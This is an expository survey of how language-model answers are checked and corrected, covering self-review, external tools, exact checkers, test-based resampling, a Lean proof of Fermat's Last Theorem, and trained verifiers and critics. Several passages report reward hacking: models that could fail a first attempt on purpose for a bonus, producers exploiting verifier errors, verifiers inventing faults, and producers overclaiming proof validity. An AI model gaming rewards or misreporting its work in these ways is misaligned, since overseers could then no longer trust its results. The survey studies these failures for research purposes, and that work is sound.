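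| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | After adjusting for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the lead's, but almost none of the document's. The document seems to have worked by making the programmers more cautious in their own parts, which would explain why the combination did best. The group chat's gain was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

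The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else about a run could have produced both the testing and the better score. The model that read the records also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours helped explain the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic. Both tasks forced a trade-off between two goals, and "safer" meant favouring one and doing worse on the other.

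The lead's result still helps show what a checker needs. The lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so its training was no different. But it could see the whole program, was required to test it and could repair the problems it found, whereas a reviewer in the same team could only approve one part or send it back.

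## Checks that bring in outside evidence

The safety lead in those teams could run the finished program and count the patients it missed. That count would not depend on how well a model judges code. For many tasks, an outside check also takes far less work than finding the answer.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

The Boolean formula from the self-review experiments has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible assignments, and a program may have to search through many of them. Testing one assignment takes a single pass through the formula, with at most 120 lookups if each clause has three parts. Adding a variable doubles the number of assignments but hardly lengthens the test.

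A language model may not benefit from this difference, because it has to work through the pass in text and can make a mistake on any clause, whereas a program carries out the pass exactly. Some newer models do gain from reviewing their satisfiability answers, but that gain depends on the models as well as on the problem.

The generation-verification gap is a model's advantage in judging answers over producing them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The gap is computational when a solution is hard to find but easy to test, as with the formula. It is factual when a model recognises a fact it cannot recall, and aesthetic when a model prefers writing that is better than it can produce.

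For a model that checks its own answers, let α be the share of its answers that are wrong. Let a be the share of right answers it accepts and b the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − α) × a + α × b − (1 − α).

The first two terms add up to the share of correct verdicts. The last term, 1 − α, is the share of correct answers, which is also the score of a checker that accepts everything. So the gap is negative whenever the model rejects more correct answers than incorrect ones.

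Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The formula then gives a gap of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5, or 0.34. But if the producer were right more than about 81% of the time, a checker with the same two rates would reject more right answers than wrong ones, and the gap would be negative. The checker may also reject less than 88% of wrong answers in a real loop, because the false scores in this test were corrupted versions of the true ones, and models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily.

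To find out how the factual gap arises, the researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. The gap shrank with more training, though it never closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

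The gap could also reverse. When the researchers trained the models on a changed answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. A supervisor in this state would approve outdated answers that it would no longer give.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could state well-documented facts, such as recent share prices, and also recognise them. On less documented facts there was a gap between the two abilities, and for some old lottery draws the models could do neither. More reasoning effort did not close the gap. A model that never learned a fact needs to get it from an outside source.

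### What each kind of evidence establishes

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried, but not what it does on other inputs or whether the tests check for the right behavior.

In its programming experiments, *Reflexion* had the model write its own tests, at most six per problem. The model ran its program against them and used any failures to write advice for its next attempt. With GPT-4, this method solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77%, slightly less than the 80% GPT-4 solved alone. The quality of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Of the programs that passed all their tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. A model that misreads a problem can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests.

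Existing software can provide a much tougher test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three kinds of processor. Building the kernel tests a great deal of C, but it does not show that the compiler translates every valid program correctly.

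A search shows that a page contains a statement, but the page may be wrong or out of date, and a model still has to judge whether it answers the question. Davidson and colleagues add that retrieved pages increasingly contain text written by language models, so a search may return a model's error as evidence for that same error.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use both kinds of evidence in one loop. A model answered a question, queried a tool, used the tool's output to critique its answer, and then revised it. For factual questions the tool was Google, and the model received up to 400 characters from the top page for each query. For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program and received its result or error message. The researchers also ran the loop without the tool's output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ChatGPT.

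| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA, combining facts | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic problems | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, problems about tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

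Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial. Their results on factual questions support this, since ChatGPT gained 6.7 points on average with search and 1.5 without it. But on mathematics, about four fifths of the gain remained without the interpreter's output. The 12-point rise on TabMWP with no outside information suggests that the first prompt did not produce the best answers the model could give. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on SVAMP with or without the tool.

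The same paper used Perspective API, a program that rates how offensive a text is, to make ChatGPT's writing less toxic. ChatGPT wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. At first, 19.2% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation. That share fell to 4.0% when ChatGPT used the program's ratings as feedback, but rose from 19.2% to 22.3% when it rated its own text. Perspective API also graded the final results, so the experiment shows that this feedback can lower the program's own ratings, but people might rate the text differently.

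A simulator runs a proposed plan in a model of the world. It can show that each action is possible at that point in the plan and that the last one reaches the goal, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the model itself. For example, a plan to lift a block may pass in simulation but fail on a real table because the block is too heavy for the robot.

A proof checker verifies that a conclusion follows from stated axioms by permitted steps, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

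### Three puzzles with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how much of a loop's success comes from the check and how much from the feedback. They gave GPT-4 three kinds of problem that a program can check exactly:

- In the Game of 24, a program works out the proposed expression and compares the result with 24.
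- In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program looks at each connection in turn.
- In planning, the model lists the actions that rearrange some blocks into a required pattern. A plan checker called VAL follows the actions one by one, much as a simulator would. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic as the ordinary Blocksworld but disguises the names, so that an action might be "succumb" and a condition "pain".

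In the first arrangement, GPT-4 answered, then judged and criticised its answer in a separate request. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds. In the second, a program judged the answers instead, and the researchers varied whether its feedback was only "wrong", the first error, or a list of every error. In the third, the software repeatedly sent GPT-4 the original question, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer or the tries ran out.

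The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 problems of each kind.

| Arrangement | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program, bare verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program, 15 fresh tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
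| Program, 25 fresh tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Vote over 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on every task except Blocksworld. On graph colouring, this happened because GPT-4 could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones, so a wrong colouring was slightly more likely to pass than a correct one. When checking its own work, it would reject a correct colouring, keep revising, and run out of rounds with a worse one. A program can easily check a colouring, but GPT-4's criticisms often mentioned connections that did not exist.

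GPT-4's judgements also did not always match its own calculations. Among Game of 24 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but marked only 79.1% as correct.

Replacing GPT-4's verdict with the program's raised the score on every task. The amount of detail in the feedback mostly made little difference. On graph colouring, listing every error did slightly worse than giving only a verdict, and 15 fresh tries with no feedback did slightly better. Fresh tries also take less computation, because the input does not grow with each failed attempt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one.

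Blocksworld is a large exception, since naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. The same kind of message did not help on Mystery Blocksworld. The two tasks are logically identical, so the messages contained equivalent information. GPT-4 could possibly use a message about a familiar action, such as picking up a block, but not one about a disguised action.

Feedback may also matter more when it supplies information missing from the question. In *CRITIC*, revision with search results beat the best of several fresh answers by 4.5 points for one model and 3.3 for the other, when an oracle label identified which answers were incorrect and needed revision. The advantage may well have come from the facts in the search results. A colouring problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so a critique of a colouring adds no facts.

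An exact check cannot help if the model never produces a correct answer. GPT-4 solved 40% of the networks in 15 tries. If it had a 16% chance of colouring each network correctly on every try, it would have solved about 93%. Its successes must have been concentrated on certain networks, while it failed repeatedly on many others.

### Models propose and programs check

Stechly and colleagues propose systems, which they call LLM-Modulo, where the model generates ideas and sound programs accept or reject them. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. If it also accepts every right answer, as in these puzzles, it cannot lower the score, because a correct first answer passes at once. This prevents the loss of right answers that harms many self-correction loops.

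For practical tasks, they expect no single program to be enough. They suggest using several partial critics, each testing the solution against one criterion, and accepting the solution only if it passes every test. For a travel plan, one program might add up the costs and another compare the train times, but whether the hotel is pleasant would remain outside the formal check. People would also have to write down the budget and other requirements in a form the programs can test.

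The scores are out of date. In the later experiments by Wan and colleagues, o3-mini solved 87% of its Game of 24 problems without help. A stronger producer needs fewer tries, but checking the result with a program that does the arithmetic is still more reliable than asking the model to check it.

### Why more tries cannot fix weak tests

Software rarely comes with a checker that accepts only correct programs. A faulty program may pass its tests, so a system that keeps trying until a program passes will sometimes return a faulty one.

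Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of those were correct.

One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also turned every number into a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they did not catch this. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. The accepted but faulty programs also tended to be less readable than the correct ones.

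Suppose that on a given problem each try has a chance c of producing a correct program and a chance f of producing a faulty one that passes the tests. The system discards everything else and tries again. The first program to pass is correct with probability

c / (c + f).

This formula does not depend on the number of tries. If c is 10% and f is 5%, two thirds of the accepted programs will be correct, whether the system allows one try or a million. More tries only make it more likely that some program passes. Shared blind spots limited the reliability of repeated model judges in the same way.

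Weaker models more often produced faulty programs that passed the tests. A weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by retrying, however much computation it uses, if its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from programming problems that had poor tests.

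Over a set of problems, extra tries can lower the quality of the programs returned. Suppose 50 problems are easy, with c at 80% and f at 1%, and 50 are hard, with c at 2% and f at 4%. The system solves most of the easy problems on the first try, so later tries go mainly to the hard ones, where faulty programs pass twice as often as correct ones. The last column of the table adds one point for each correct program returned and subtracts four for each faulty one.

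| Tries allowed | Correct programs returned | Faulty programs returned | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 2.5 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 6.3 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 57.1 | 16.0 | −6.9 |
| Unlimited | 66.0 | 34.0 | −69.8 |

In this example the system should stop after two tries, even if computation is free. With real programs and the same four-to-one penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At a high enough penalty, the best policy for a weak model was not to try at all. The best number of tries varied between models. Faulty programs built up more slowly with extra tries for the Code Llama family than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers could not explain why.

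Their experiment favored the checker in one respect, since people wrote the tests and the tests rejected no correct programs. Tests written by a model may do worse on both counts, as the MBPP result in *Reflexion* suggests. In either case, testing more of what the program should do lowers f and so raises the ceiling, while extra sampling changes neither f nor c.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

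With a proof checker, f is zero for practical purposes, and a system can keep trying for as long as its resources allow. The most ambitious use so far is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in August 2026, dozens of agents running a Claude model took 11 days to translate a simplified version of Wiles's proof into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof for human readers skips steps that seem obvious, but a Lean proof must include all of them, and much of the mathematics had never been written in Lean. The result has about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines.

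The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. An agent could split a statement into parts or try to prove it, and Lean accepted only complete proofs. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, on the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. An uncaught mistake like this might have wasted hours of the agents' work, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

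Prove2Me compiled each proof separately and assumed the smaller statements were true, so a circular argument could in principle have been marked "proved". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement fixed in advance. Another, which reimplements the core of Lean in a different programming language, also accepted the proof.

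People chose the theorem and wrote its one-line formal statement, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, who directed the work, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish the part on a theorem of Mazur's soon. His group at Columbia University had designed Prove2Me, and the team switched to it after earlier attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents in those attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean could reject a faulty proof, but it could not help decide which theorem to prove next or how to organise the agents.

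Lean also doesn't test whether a proof is useful to mathematicians. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude describes its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as unreadable as mathematics. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word repeats of another. The proofs of several famous results cover only the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, called the work extraordinary. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Wiles had already proved the theorem.

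*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, published in November, with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one seventh as long. These agents had a considerable head start. Their instructions listed the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove on the way to it. They also received the definitions needed to state them, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and only proofs that Lean accepted counted.

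## Training models to criticise, verify and correct

A test or a proof checker supplies evidence while the system is working, and training can supply some in advance. A checking model trained on thousands of answers marked by people or programs learns about past errors, and may recognise a kind of mistake that the model that produced the answer does not. Prompting a model to check more carefully does not change the network. Even a trained checker has learned only about kinds of error and has no new evidence about the particular answer it is checking.

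Developers mostly train models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example texts and adjust the network to make those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

### From marking answers to marking steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems together with a verifier trained to mark solutions to them. Their method has four steps:

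1. They fine-tune a producer on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions, going through the set only twice. Longer training made the producer's solutions too alike.
2. The producer writes 100 solutions to each of these problems, and software labels each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They train a separate model on the labelled solutions to predict, after every token, how likely the solution is to be right.
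4. For a new problem, the producer writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest.

The system needs the true answers only during training, so it can then work on problems whose answers nobody knows. The verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. It did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A large producer with a small verifier did better than a small producer with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the working.

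The labels were also flawed because they counted a solution as right even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues instead trained a verifier on human labels for each step. It estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60. If one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06, and that step's low probability shows where the problem lies.

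Multiplying the step scores assumes that one wrong step spoils everything after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for models that can correct themselves. A solution in which the model notices and corrects a mistake would still score 0.06, so training on such scores could discourage the self-correction that developers want. The paper sketches an alternative that treats reasoning as a network of statements, in which a correction can delete a mistaken statement.

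### Critics that write feedback

The producer cannot learn from a score alone what to change. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write comments on code for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Such a critic is hard to train on ordinary code because the people judging a critique may not know what it missed. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should find. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training the critic.

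Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The contractors' rankings were only as good as their knowledge of the bugs, so this result supports the idea that a critic benefits from information in its training data. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many planted bugs as a critic trained on them.

On code with errors that models had made themselves, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers note that better human reviewers surely exist.

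CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. The software generates 28 critiques of each program and scores each one for quality, adding a bonus for every passage it comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more mistakes. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Without a person to remove the false alarms, each one may lead the producer to change correct code.

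The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques substantially lowered the ratings of only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the reviewers saw only answers it had flagged, while the second raters saw answers nobody had flagged. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

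### Why examples of correction are not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to answer a problem and then revise its answer without outside help. They first tried the obvious approach, fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections, and compared it with their own method, SCoRe, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH competition problems. They also tested SCoRe with Gemini 1.0 Pro on the HumanEval programming problems. Figures in the table are percentages of all problems.

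| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no extra training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, the model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| MATH, the same plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH, wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| MATH, the same plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
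| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, no extra training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, wrong answers paired with right ones | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

When every training example showed a successful correction, the model learned to change answers but not when to keep them. Adding examples in which a correct answer was left unchanged made the model too reluctant to change its answers. In one case it stopped correcting altogether, which is an instance of what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

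The other failure is distribution shift. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting the old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. In the programming experiments, the model fine-tuned on pairs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but its second attempts on HumanEval were worse than its first.

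Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift because the model keeps training on its current mistakes. But self-correction can still collapse: the model may learn to get its first answer right and then repeat it, since this earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to improve the first answer. SCoRe uses two stages of training to discourage this.

In the first stage, only the second answer y₂ earns a reward, and a penalty holds the first answers close to those of the original model. The training maximises the average of

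r(y₂) − β × D,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D measures how far the distribution of first answers has moved from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the first answers can hardly change, the model can gain only by revising them better.

In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)). The second attempt therefore earns 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −α for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. With such an α, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by failing its first attempt on purpose. This evidently did not happen in mathematics, since first-attempt accuracy improved. On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy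 fell by about a point.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH. The model's second attempt scored 11.2 points below its first before training and 4.4 points above it afterwards. About 14 of those 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the training mainly raised CL, the chance that a right answer stays right after a round of self-correction. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

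A stricter comparison gives the first answer the same advantages as the revision, including training, as Kamoi and colleagues recommend. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model for a single attempt, the model reached 61.8% on MATH. SCoRe's second attempts reached 64.4%, so learning to revise added 2.6 points. SCoRe's revisions also beat voting, which none of the prompted methods in Mirzaei's tests had reliably done. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions for first answers and half for revisions of them raised it by 10.5. The SCoRe result covers only one round of revision, because the researchers did not train for more.

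### A verifier, a check on the verifier and a producer that marks itself

SCoRe needs problems with an answer key or a set of tests. Mathematical proofs have neither, and a model that has learned to reach correct final answers may still write invalid proofs and call them valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a verifier trained on human judgement.

They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts gave a sample of the proofs a score s of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and the closer its prediction s′ was to the experts' score, the larger its reward:

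1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, m. The reports' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings.

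The producer had a similar weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to claim success even if the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues made the assessment part of its reward. In a correctly formatted response, the producer writes a proof, lists the proof's faults and gives it a score s′. The verifier supplies s, the meta-verification supplies m, and the reward is

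R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Suppose m is 1. A flawed proof earns 0 if the producer calls it perfect and 0.24 if the producer accurately reports its faults. A correct proof earns 1 if the producer recognises it as correct and 0.76 if the producer calls it completely wrong. The producer does best by finding and fixing faults before finishing, and reporting any it can't fix.

As the producer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. At first, experts labelled new proofs with help from the verifier's reports. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It ran the verifier many times on each proof, used repeated meta-verification to confirm the reported faults, and gave the proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports. In checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

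For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same number Huang and Yang's prompted loop had solved using models without such training. It earned 73.8% of the points on China's 2024 national olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

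The evidence for how much self-assessment contributed is weaker. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, average proof scores rose as the model revised its work more times, and the proofs it rated highest scored better than average. But the system's own verifier graded these proofs. On the competition problems the model failed to solve, it usually identified real faults in its proofs, which a prompted model often does not.

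### Reflection before the answer

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Remarks such as "wait" and "let me check" in the models' reasoning look like self-correction. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what these remarks accomplish. The researchers took 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

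More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Most first answers were already right, so the share of reflections that correct an error understates the value of reflection. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues used a small model to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer. Qwen3-8B wrote 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore left about a fifth fewer errors. That may be worth the extra tokens on a hard problem, but the models reflected more on easy ones.

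Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *FoE*, which compared the first solution in a chain of reasoning with later ones on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it in 1% to 8% of cases, depending on the model and test (calculated from their published shares). In every combination of model and test they tabulated, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, but they used different tests and compared first answers only with the final answer.

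Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a real correction 67% of the time. In later solutions, it mostly made what they call fake corrections, rewording its reasoning but keeping the same faulty logic.

### Recovering from errors that someone else inserted

In other experiments, the same kind of model recovered well. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) first repeated Tyen and colleagues' error-finding test. Depending on the task, GPT-4 located the first mistake in 17% to 62% of solutions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located it in 64% to 92%. The o3 results were mostly above the 60% to 70% at which Tyen and colleagues expected correction to help.

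They then cut off the reasoning of nine models at various points, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text, and let each model continue. In most conditions, at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly all problems. The models often expressed doubt just after the insertion. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about half its normal level, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other change. Doubt therefore seems to help, although the rewriting may have altered other things too.

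In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared inserted errors with natural ones. They put an arithmetic mistake into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning kept the mistake and reached a wrong conclusion, yet the final answer was right. When the models' reasoning went wrong on its own, the final answer was right in no more than about 11% of cases. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so each model could find the right path again.

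One would expect this difference if natural errors cluster on questions the model cannot solve. It also limits what planted errors can show about a checking loop, which needs to catch the producer's own errors. Kang and colleagues do not count catching a mistake before the first answer as reflection, so their results do not rule out that models correct many mistakes before that point.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined whole chains of reasoning in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. On a set of competition problems, small models trained for reasoning reached the right answer in 40.8% of the cases where GPT-4o had found a fault in the reasoning, compared with 17.8% for similar models without that training. These figures include lucky guesses. On a test of logical reasoning, the models trained for reasoning did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. When one reasoning model answered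 the same question eight times, attempts that contained a self-correction were right more often, by 27 percentage points on average. Attempts that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as those that did not. The comparison cannot show that the corrections caused the success.

A model's activations may also contain information about errors that its written verdict leaves out. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. It ranked a correct chain of reasoning above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. The model's own average confidence was 4.55 out of 5 when its reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to repair the errors.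 Phan and colleagues did improve error detection by adjusting activations, but they derived the adjustment from inserted mistakes. A trained classifier could still serve as a verifier that flags answers for a correction loop to reject.

### Whether training teaches correction or better first answers

Kang and colleagues also examined what models learn from reflective examples. They fine-tuned two models on chains of reasoning cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. The longest chains gave accuracy about 4 points higher than the shortest. Reflection contributed 0.3 points of this gain, and better first answers contributed the rest. Raising the share of examples that contained a real correction from none to all did not consistently change how often the models fixed a wrong answer. In two other models, reinforcement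 learning raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the gain from reflection was at most 0.3 points.

*Reflective Recovery* (September 2026) reports better results from teaching models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to fix their own mistakes. On difficult reasoning tests, this worked better than fine-tuning on correct answers alone, and it kept improving as the amount of data grew, while the alternative stalled or failed. Distribution shift may explain the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, who used corrections of a different model's mistakes. The trained models used phrases such as "reconsider" more often, but this does not establish that corrections produced the higher scores. Better first answers could have produced them, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

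### When the verifier is wrong

A producer can exploit a verifier's mistakes without being trained to. Cobbe and colleagues found that as their smaller verifier (6 billion parameters) chose among more solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. A large set of solutions is likely to include a few wrong ones that the verifier rates very highly, and a system that returns the top-scoring solution will select one of them.

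Reinforcement learning takes this further by training the producer to give high-scoring answers more often. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of faulty argument, the producer can learn to use it more. The false-accept rate may then be much higher than the one the developer measured before training. The same problem arose in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when the verifier itself was trained. It invented faults in its reports and was still rewarded, because the reward depended only on the score it gave.

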